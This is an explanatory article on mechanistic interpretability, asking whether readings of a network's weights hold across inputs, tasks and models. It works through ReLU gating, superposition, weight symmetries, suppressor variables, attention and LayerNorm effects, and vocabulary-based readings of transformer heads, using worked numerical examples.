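# Whether interpretations of a neural network's weights hold across contexts and inputs

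## What does it mean to interpret a network's weights?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The network's weights are the numbers that control those steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. After that, the weights stay fixed. Interpreting a network means explaining, in terms a person can follow, how it gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for this explanation in the network's parts and the connections between them.

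An explanation of what a weight does often holds for only some inputs, even though the weight itself is the same for every input. This is partly because of how a network computes.

### Units, weights and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes the values of earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results, usually together with a constant (the bias). The sum then passes through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones to zero. The value that comes out is the unit's activation on that input. For earlier activations a₁, a₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a bias b, the activation is

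ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b).

A positive weight excites, meaning that the later unit's sum increases as the earlier unit becomes more active, while a negative weight inhibits by decreasing that sum. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Image networks usually apply the same small grid of weights across the whole picture, so a "unit" there means a channel, which responds to one pattern wherever it occurs. The connection between two channels is then a grid of weights, such as five by five, with one weight for each relative position.

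Current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that later interpretability work has built on. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through one matrix of weights and adds its output back through another. Attention layers contain several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain units like those described above and work on each position separately. A last matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a final step converts these scores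 into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight, gives the direct connection between the two layers, however many lie between them. They also point out that many units must share the stream's dimensions. One MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the units that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

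### Features, superposition and circuits

A weight between two units explains little unless one knows what the units stand for. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or text in French. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the word has no agreed formal definition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, which in the simplest case is a single unit.

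Many units in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic units make weights hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, that connection amounts to 25 connections, and nobody can consider any of them on its own.

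One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer stores two features in a single number, one as a positive amount and the other as a negative amount. A ReLU recovers the first feature whenever the second is absent, and a ReLU applied to the number with its sign flipped recovers the second whenever the first is absent. When both features occur at once, they partly cancel, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact comparison of ReLU and linear readouts for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small trained networks to study the trade-off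 between storing more features and avoiding interference, for example with five features in two dimensions, and varied how rare the features were.

Storing several features in the same units works only while those features seldom occur together, which depends on the data. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector that responds to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several units that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they do not appear together. Photographs of dogs in cars would make the two harder to distinguish, even though the weights had not changed.

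However, a network can have polysemantic units without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that this can happen when each feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, but those directions do not line up with the units.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. To check whether a part matters, researchers ablate it (remove it or replace its value) and see what changes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do this with single weights. They run a language model twice on the same text, once as trained and once with one weight set to zero, and compare the next-token predictions at every position. The weight matters most at the positions where the predictions differ most.

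### The ambition to read weights

Before 2020, researchers who published pictures of a network's weights mostly showed the first layer, where the weights connect directly to the image's colour values. In the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*, researchers set out to interpret the deeper layers too. The first article, *Zoom In*, appeared in March 2020 and proposed that individual units, and even individual weights, are worth serious investigation.

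Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. They held that both features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood". They also conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but had only anecdotal evidence for this. They called all three claims speculative and compared them with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

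Olah and colleagues' most thorough example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation, and together the units cover the full circle. They take most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. In the five-by-five grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. When the early detector had the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve were negative. The pattern of weights rotated with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

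The grid of weights can be read as a fairly simple procedure. At each point along a possible curve, a short piece of curve at the matching angle counts as evidence for the curve, and a piece at the opposing angle counts against it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) put this reading to a demanding test by building curve detectors from scratch on the same principles. On artificial images of curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-made detectors behaved approximately like the trained ones.

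This evidence is about as strong as any for an interpretation of weights, but it still has gaps. Olah and colleagues computed the grids they show by multiplying two successive sets of weights, which ignores the ReLU between them. They did not explain the role of the many smaller weights that also lead into the curve detectors, and they could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus activates the units. A comparison on artificial curves does little to rule this out, since it tests how the units respond to curves, not what else in an ordinary photograph might activate them.

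Interpretations become more elaborate deeper in the network. A circuit for dog heads spans four layers, with one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and then both feed units that respond to a head facing either way.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses a similar comparison, describing the field's ambitious hope as reading a network like a program to get a description of its computation that does not depend on context. Weights are the natural place to look for such a description because a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where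 the two appear.

### Where an interpretation comes from

Evidence about what a part of a network does can come from the weights, from activations on some dataset, or from pictures and text examples that a person looks at and labels. Researchers used all three kinds to argue that certain neurons are curve detectors.

The grids and the hand-made copy came from the weights, which also showed that units taking input from curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. Such evidence is appealing largely because it does not require a collection of inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, uses the weights partly because methods based on activations need large datasets. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is an extreme case, in which a language model receives another network's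 weights as text and cannot run that network.

Activations show how a unit responds to the inputs that someone chose to run. Olah and colleagues collected the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, that excited each curve detector most. They also rotated such photographs and found that one detector's response fell as that of its neighbour in the family rose. This evidence can only be as broad as the dataset. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the concern that methods for breaking activations into features may pick up regularities in the activations that are not necessarily the features the network's computation uses. A broader dataset would not obviously solve this problem.

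People usually look at pictures or text examples before writing a label. For image networks, the picture is often a feature visualisation, which is an image generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. For language models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, show text snippets that activate a feature to different degrees, along with the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers. They wrote their labels by hand because they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. A hand-written label can still describe a feature's role in one prompt better than it describes the feature in general. For example, to explain how a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, they put several features into a group for Jordan, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

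Interpretations usually combine these sources. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, propose reverse engineering a network by understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. Voss and colleagues likewise describe feature visualisations as automatic variable names for neurons. When a weight is said to "connect wheels to cars", its value comes from the network's weights, but the labels "wheels" and "cars" come from other evidence, usually a set of pictures or a sample of text. If "wheels" describes the first neuron poorly on some new kind of image, the statement is wrong for those images, even though the weight's value is still correct.

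### What can change between one setting and another

The claim that an interpretation generalises is vague until one says what is supposed to vary. At least these changes of setting need separate treatment:

- Fresh inputs of the same kind. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut a body of text into twelve slices, had a language model describe when a weight matters on the basis of one slice, and scored the description on others. This is a mild test, but it catches descriptions that fit only the accidents of one sample.
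- Inputs of another kind. A person may label a unit from ordinary photographs and then meet it in a network that is processing drawings or X-rays, or label a feature from English prose and apply the label to computer code.
- Another task or prompt format. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition with prompts such as "calc: 36+59=", and chose the prefix because the smaller of their two models did much better with it. Whether the same features do the work when the sum stands in the middle of a story is a further question.
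- Another network, which may differ in its design, its training data, or only in the random numbers from which training started.

An interpretation that holds under one of these changes is only weakly supported under the others. A description of a weight could hold on every new children's story but fail on a legal contract, and a circuit that fully explains how one model does addition could have no counterpart in another model.

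### Fixed weights, changing effects

A single ReLU unit illustrates the difficulty in all of these cases, which is that the same weight can affect the unit's activation on one input and not on another. Suppose the unit has a weight of +2 from a wheel detector, a weight of −3 from a fur detector, and no bias. On a photograph where the wheel detector has activation 1 and the fur detector 0, the weighted sum is 2, so the unit's activation is also 2. Ablating the wheel weight lowers it to 0. On a second photograph, both detectors have activation 1. The sum is −1, which the ReLU turns to 0. Ablating the wheel weight lowers the sum to −3, but the activation is still 0. On a third photograph, which has no wheels, the wheel detector's activation is 0, so ablating the weight doesn't change even the sum.

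Ameisen and colleagues make the same separation for features in language models. Along the simplest path between two features, straight through the residual stream, the influence on a given prompt is the activation of the earlier feature times a virtual weight:

influence = activation × virtual weight.

The virtual weight is the same on every prompt, but the activation varies. Features also influence one another through attention heads, and the strength of that influence also depends on where the heads attend in the text. Ameisen and colleagues want a context-independent description that captures what the network does in every context, but most of their paper traces the computation on one prompt at a time. *Circuit Insights* (2025) relies more on the weights, with the working assumption that the strongest connections between features tend to hold across contexts. It supports this assumption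 with a comparison on the prompt "The team completed all", where two strong connections found from the weights also appeared in the circuit traced from the prompt. Because the comparison covers only one prompt, it doesn't establish how often the two methods agree.

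## Why can a fixed weight mean different things on different inputs?

In the example with wheels and fur, a weight of +2 raised a unit's activation on one photograph and did nothing on two others. A weight's effect varies partly because of the ReLU, but also because of correlations among the inputs and the divisions that a transformer performs in its attention and normalisation steps. Even before any input comes in, the number 2 means little on its own.

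### The size of a weight

Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input x through a weight of 2 and passes its activation on through a weight of 3. It contributes 3 × ReLU(2x) to the next layer. For x = 1.5, the activation is 3 and the contribution is 9. Now change the incoming weight to 20 and the outgoing weight to 0.3. The activation becomes 30, but the contribution is still 9. The two versions agree for every x, because

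ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c,

so the factor of 10 on the way in cancels the factor of one tenth on the way out. If the unit has a bias, one multiplies that by 10 as well.

The product of the two weights is 6 in both versions, and the signs stay the same because c must be positive, but the relative sizes of a unit's incoming weights can change. The earlier unit had a weight of +2 from a wheel detector and −3 from a fur detector, which makes fur look one and a half times as important as wheels. If the wheel detector is rescaled so that its activations are ten times larger, its outgoing weight becomes +0.2. Fur then looks fifteen times as important, although the network computes exactly the same thing. Virtual weights between ReLU features have the same problem. Making a feature's activations larger makes its virtual weights to later features smaller, so a ranking of virtual weights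 by size depends on how the activations are scaled.

Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, as long as each unit's weights move with it. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that, within a broad class of well-behaved transformations, only rescaling, reordering and combinations of the two preserve the function at every setting of the weights. Particular networks can allow other changes too, and Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that such networks are not isolated exceptions. For example, a unit that takes its inputs from other ReLU units never activates if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because those inputs are never negative. Changing its outgoing weight from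 3 to 3,000 then has no effect on the function.

Transformers allow even more freedom to change weights without changing the function. An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors from the positions it can attend to. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the keys leaves these comparisons the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by the same constant changes the gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each weight. A ranking of attention heads by gradient size can therefore change even though the function has not.

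In practice, training partly determines these sizes. Deng and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes each unit's incoming and outgoing weights towards balance. In the one-input example, it would push both weights towards about 2.45, keeping their product at 6. So the sizes in a trained network carry some information, but part of it reflects how the network was trained rather than what it computes.

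### Paths that switch on and off

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, the whole computation fits in one line:

f(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁ x.

W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units and W₂ the weights out of them. D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit whose weighted sum is positive and a 0 for every other unit. Only D(x) depends on the input, and multiplying W₁ by it sets the rows for inactive units to zero.

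A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Unit A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), unit B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output is 3A + B. On the input (2, 1), the weighted sums are 1 and 3, so both units are active and the output is 6. On the input (1, 2), the sums are −1 and 3, so A outputs 0 and the network outputs 3. The path from x₁ through A to the output has weights 1 and 3. It contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 on (2, 1), partly offset by the path from x₂ through A, and nothing on (1, 2).

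Multiplying out W₂ D(x) W₁ gives a single effective weight from each input to the output. This small network has four possible sets of them:

| Active units | Example input | Effective weight of x₁ | Effective weight of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| B only | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A only | (1, −2) | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| Neither | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing x₂ lowers the output near (2, 1) and raises it near (1, 2). Someone who studied only inputs like (2, 1) would conclude that x₂ inhibits the output. That would be correct for those inputs, but the sign would be wrong for inputs like (1, 2).

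Larger networks work in the same way. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how they divide the input space into regions, each with its own pattern of active and inactive units. Within a region the network is linear, apart from a constant if there are biases, so its effective weights are fixed there. Each added unit doubles the number of possible patterns, so 20 units allow more than a million, though not all of them need occur. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) write a network's output as the inner product of two vectors, one holding the values that the weights give to each path and the other, which depends on the input, recording which paths are open.

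Switching of this kind makes it hard to trace features through the MLP layers of a language model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of an experiment on one sentence in which a feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether a Polish surname could appear without activating it. The usual measure of influence multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the rate at which the later feature responds to it. When the path runs through an MLP layer, that rate also depends on the input. Averaging the rate over many inputs gives a more general number, but the average doesn't describe any particular input.

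One approach is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to give the same output through fewer active features. The direct influence of one transcoder feature on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed virtual weight. This makes the fixed part easy to find, but its effect still depends on the input. Each transcoder feature has its own ReLU, so a virtual weight can contribute to a feature's input while the feature stays at zero. The transcoder is also only an approximation of the layer it replaces.

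### Weights that cancel noise

The meaning of a weight can be unclear even without a ReLU. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why with an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the disturbance:

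x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d.

The best linear estimate of the signal is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. x₂ has no statistical relation to the signal, but it improves the estimate by removing noise. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Because the weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, a reader might wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the signal, and a surgeon who relied on that conclusion could cut in the wrong place.

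Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights that extract a signal from the pattern that the signal leaves in the data. To get from one to the other, write the model's estimate as ŝ = Wᵀx, where W holds the weights, and assume that all variables have an average of zero. Then look for the pattern A that best describes the data in terms of the estimate:

x = Aŝ + ε,

where the remainder ε has no correlation with ŝ. Multiply both sides by ŝᵀ and average over the data. The term with ε drops out, which leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = A Cov(ŝ). Since ŝ = Wᵀx, the left side equals Cov(x) W, and therefore

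A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹.

In the two-sensor example, suppose the signal and the disturbance are independent, with variances 1 and 4. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The estimate has variance 1, so dividing by this variance leaves A = (1, 0). The pattern correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

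A suppressor can have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the correct class is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the weighted combination. One can read the weights as a pattern only when the inputs are uncorrelated with each other, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain recordings. Units in a neural network that respond to the same image or sentence are probably correlated too.

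The weight of −1 is still important, because ablating it changes the estimate to s + d and raises the error variance from 0 to 4. The weights correctly describe what the model does with x₂, while the pattern describes which inputs contain the signal. Researchers disagree about explanation methods partly because they want answers to different questions. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) found that most of the methods they studied give suppressors some importance, which they treat as a failure. It is a failure if the goal is to learn which inputs are related to the outcome, but someone reverse engineering the network would miss half of the mechanism if a method gave x₂ no importance.

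Suppressors also occur in non-linear models, where their effect can vary from input to input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct an example in which a classifier must tell whether two signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The inputs are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and the disturbance d itself. The best classifier removes d from the first two inputs and multiplies the results. This product changes at a rate of s₁ − s₂ as the third input increases, so the effective weight on the disturbance is +1 when the signals are 2 and 1, and −1 when they are 1 and 2. Gjølbye and colleagues apply a version of Haufe's correction to the data around each input, which reduces the importance of the third input to zero.

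The gap between weights and patterns is also large in classifiers trained on language models' activations. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 linear classifiers on the internal activations of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each classifier predicted whether an activation vector from the model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer if inserted into a run where the model answers directly. They compared each classifier's weights with its pattern by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The median was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The weights also depended more on the training questions than the patterns did. They trained five versions of each classifier, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time.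 The two least similar sets of weights had a median similarity of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the two least similar patterns. These classifiers are not part of the language models, but a unit inside a model also takes a weighted sum of correlated activations.

### When the noise changes

Now suppose the weights stay at (1, −1) and x₂ still carries noise with variance 4, but this noise is independent of the noise in x₁. Subtracting x₂ no longer cancels the noise in x₁ and instead adds a second noise term, so the error variance is 4 + 4 = 8.

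| | Same noise in both inputs | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Error variance | 0 | 8 |
| Error variance after ablating the weight on x₂ | 4 | 4 |
| Pattern A | (1, 0) | (0.56, −0.44) |

A researcher who examined this model on the original data might label the weight on x₂ "cancels the noise in x₁". Ablation would support that label, because removing the weight makes the estimate worse. On the new data, the same ablation halves the error, and the label is false. Retraining the model on the new data would drive the weight on x₂ to zero.

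Haufe and colleagues' correction does not prevent this, because it depends on the covariance of the inputs and must be recalculated for each dataset. On the new data it gives x₂ a value of −0.44, even though x₂ still contains no signal. This is because the corrected values show how each input varies with the model's estimate, which now includes the noise from x₂.

### Attention and normalisation

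In a transformer, a weight's effect depends partly on the rest of the text. An attention head scores every position it can attend to. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose "London" has an exponentiated score of 4 and four other words have 1 each. "London" then receives 4/8, or half, of the head's attention. If the other four words had 3 each, "London" would receive 4/16, or a quarter. Whatever the head passes on from "London" would be half as strong, although neither the word nor any weight had changed.

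Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, adds another division. Before a layer reads from the residual stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. One can merge the subtraction, scale and shift into neighbouring weights, but not the division, because the standard deviation differs between positions. If an earlier layer has added 2 along some direction, the next layer receives 2 where the standard deviation is 1, and 0.5 where it is 4.

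Researchers often treat this divisor as a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They removed each head's output from the final residual stream, recalculated the divisor, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. Estimates that kept the old divisor were off by 49% of the average size of that change. Baroni and colleagues also replaced the divisor with a constant in all sizes of GPT-2, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the models briefly after each step. The models became only slightly worse at prediction, and in the new version of GPT-2 Small the discrepancy was zero. GPT-2, at least, can therefore largely do without this kind of dependence on context, but an interpretation of the altered model need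 not hold exactly for the original.

The softmax divisor also changes with the text, but for some heads it is fairly predictable. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) split the attention of each first-layer head in GPT-2 Small into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the words. The positional part, called the positional kernel, is how the head would spread its attention if every word were the same. The softmax divisor is then an average of word-dependent terms, weighted by this kernel. Because an average over many words varies less than an average over a few, Gibson expected fairly stable divisors in heads with broad kernels and scores that depend only weakly on the words, and found this in six heads.

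The stable value still depends on the kind of text. Some of the heads give extra attention to very common words such as "the", which are rarer in computer code, and a text written in Java had unusual divisors. Gibson therefore needed some information about the input distribution as well as the weights. He ran one ordinary "calibration text" through the model, recorded the six divisors, and treated them as constants. He could then calculate from the weights how much each vocabulary word pushes each first-layer neuron up or down through these heads. This revealed, for example, a neuron that distinguishes British and other Commonwealth spelling from American spelling, even though the neuron had not been active on the calibration text.

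On 1,000 random web texts, the calculated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. But for a neuron that responds to religious text, the method consistently underestimated the contributions on a passage from the Bible, where the frequency of common words is unusual. Gibson suggests calibrating on code when studying code. The results show that a little information about the inputs can be enough to estimate the contributions in a favourable case, but they cover only one layer of a small model, and the calculation fixes the current word as "the".

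Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, add much more information about the inputs. For each head, they average how much attention one word pays to another over a large body of text. They can then use these averages and the frozen weights to predict how the average representation of each word changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. They also tried replacing the real attention with the averages at different stages of training. Early in training, the models predicted text about as well with the averages as with real attention. The replacement began to make their predictions worse around the time they learned induction, which means continuing a passage by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word, because an average over many texts cannot supply what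 a head copies from one particular text.

### The function as a whole

The weights define a fixed function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. The weights 2 and 3 define the same function as 20 and 0.3. The matrix D(x), the softmax divisor and the standard deviation in LayerNorm all vary, but the network calculates each of them from the input by a fixed rule. A description can therefore hold on every input if it includes the conditions. In the network with units A and B, "x₂ has an effective weight of −2" is true in only one region, but adding "whenever x₁ is greater than the absolute value of x₂" makes it true on every input. That network has only four regions, so a complete list of such descriptions is practical, but the list for a large network would be far too long to read.

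A complete list would still leave out which inputs the network will receive. The function x₁ − x₂ is the same whether or not the two inputs share their noise, so someone with only the weights (1, −1) could not tell whether its error variance would be 0 or 8.

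## How are weights turned into something a person can read?

The size of a weight explains little until one knows what the weight connects, because a weight of 2 and a weight of 20 can have the same effect in two versions of the same network. Since 2021, researchers have described the two ends of a weight using pictures, words from a language model's vocabulary, and the features of transcoders.

### Pictures and grids

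*Visualizing Weights*, the article that likened weights to compiled program code, names three difficulties in reading them. The reader has to work out what the connected units represent. Many important interactions are between units several layers apart, so they can't be read from any single weight. There are also far more weights than anyone could look at.

The article deals with the first difficulty by drawing weights next to pictures of the units they connect. The weights between two layers of an image network form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a flat grid, which is easy to draw. The article puts a feature visualisation of the input unit at one end of the grid and a visualisation of the output unit at the other. The grid shows weights taken from the network, but the labels for the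 units come from the two pictures or from a closer study of the units.

Most units have many inputs, so the article also uses rows of these grids, called "small multiples", one for each of the inputs with the largest weights. For two related families of units, the grids form a table with one family along each side, which makes the rotating pattern in the curve detectors' weights easy to see.

For interactions across several layers, the article multiplies the weights of successive layers, ignoring the ReLUs between them, to get what it calls expanded weights. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 gets its strongest inputs from five detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. Expanded weights from one layer further back show that these five inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

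Ignoring the ReLUs can also hide a mechanism completely. Suppose L and R measure the amount of fine texture on the left and right of a small patch. One unit computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and a boundary detector adds the two, so its activation is |L − R|. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (L − R) + (R − L) = 0, so the expanded weights are all zero. *Visualizing Weights* reports this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector, where the expanded weights wrongly suggest that fine texture has no effect.

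The number of weights is the hardest of the three difficulties. One approach is to look only at the largest weights, but the article doesn't establish how much the many small ones matter, and they might matter because some units are polysemantic. Another is to approximate the weights with a few shared patterns. Two such patterns, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, largely explain a group of units that detect a change from one to the other. However, a shared pattern can also be polysemantic, and it doesn't correspond to a unit with its own ReLU.

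### Tokens at both ends of an attention head

A language model has parts that need no pictures, because its input and output are tokens. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weights of an attention head together until there is a token at each end. A head has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). The embedding matrix W_E turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns vectors into logits. Together they give two tables:

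query-key: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value: W_U W_O W_V W_E.

Each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table gives the head's score for attending from one token to another. The output-value table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

Multiplying the matrices also removes an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the entries of W_V and W_O but leave both tables the same.

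A very small head is enough to work through an output-value table by hand. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, with "France" embedded as (1, 0) and "Egypt" as (0, 1). The value matrix is the single row (1, −1), so the head reduces "France" to 1 and "Egypt" to −1. The output matrix is the column (2, 1), which turns these numbers back into vectors: (2, 1) for "France" and (−2, −1) for "Egypt". The unembedding has the row (1, 1) for "Paris", (−1, 0) for "Cairo" and (1, −2) for "the". The effect of "France" on "Paris" is therefore 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the other entries follow in the same way:

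| Token attended to | Effect on "Paris" | Effect on "Cairo" | Effect on "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Egypt | −3 | 2 | 0 |

A person would probably say this head maps countries to their capitals. How much it does so on a given text depends on its attention. If it attends only to "France", it raises the logit of "Paris" by 3. If it splits its attention equally between "France" and "Egypt", their effects cancel.

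Elhage and colleagues made such tables for small models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. Most heads copied. In one model, a summary statistic suggested that 10 of the 12 mainly raised the logits of the tokens they attended to, or of similar ones. The tables also explained some odd mistakes. A head can learn "keep … in mind" by attending from "in" back to "keep" and then raising "mind". If the same head also learns "keep … at bay", it has to raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at" too, because one table covers only where the head attends and the other only which tokens it raises.

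Even for these models, the tables are not easy to read, since with about 50,000 tokens a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues also warn that one head may have a weight of zero for some function only because another head already performs it. They compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the procedure is clear but there is far too much to keep in mind.

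### Reading deeper layers through the vocabulary

In a deeper model, a head in a later layer no longer reads plain token embeddings. Suppose an earlier layer has added (0, 1) to the residual stream at the position of "France". The small head now reads (1, 1), computes 1 − 1 = 0 and passes nothing on, although its table still has a 3 for "France" and "Paris".

Researchers have used the vocabulary for deeper layers anyway, as an approximation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to the "logit lens" of 2020, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. Dar, Geva and colleagues applied the same idea to the weights themselves in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). They multiply the incoming or outgoing weights of an MLP unit by the embedding matrix, which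 gives a score for every token. A person then reads the highest-scoring tokens and looks for a theme, such as months or organs of the body.

Dar and colleagues give examples from GPT-2 that are often easy to label but are not typical. They drew these examples from units whose incoming and outgoing weights shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens, and only about 5% of units met that condition.

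Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested vocabulary readings more systematically. Their method, MAPS, starts from a list of word pairs for a relation, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second word is among the top entries in the first word's row of the output-value table. They compared these scores with what the heads of Llama 3.1 8B did on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In one version of the test, they forced each head to attend only to the word in question. In the other, it attended as usual. The correlations across heads include:

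| Relation | Attention forced onto the word | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |

So the table is a good guide for capitals but a poor one for last letters once the rest of the text has an influence. Ablation also supported many of the readings. In Pythia 12B, ablating the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores reduced accuracy on that task from 97% to 0%, while ablating random heads reduced it only to 95%.

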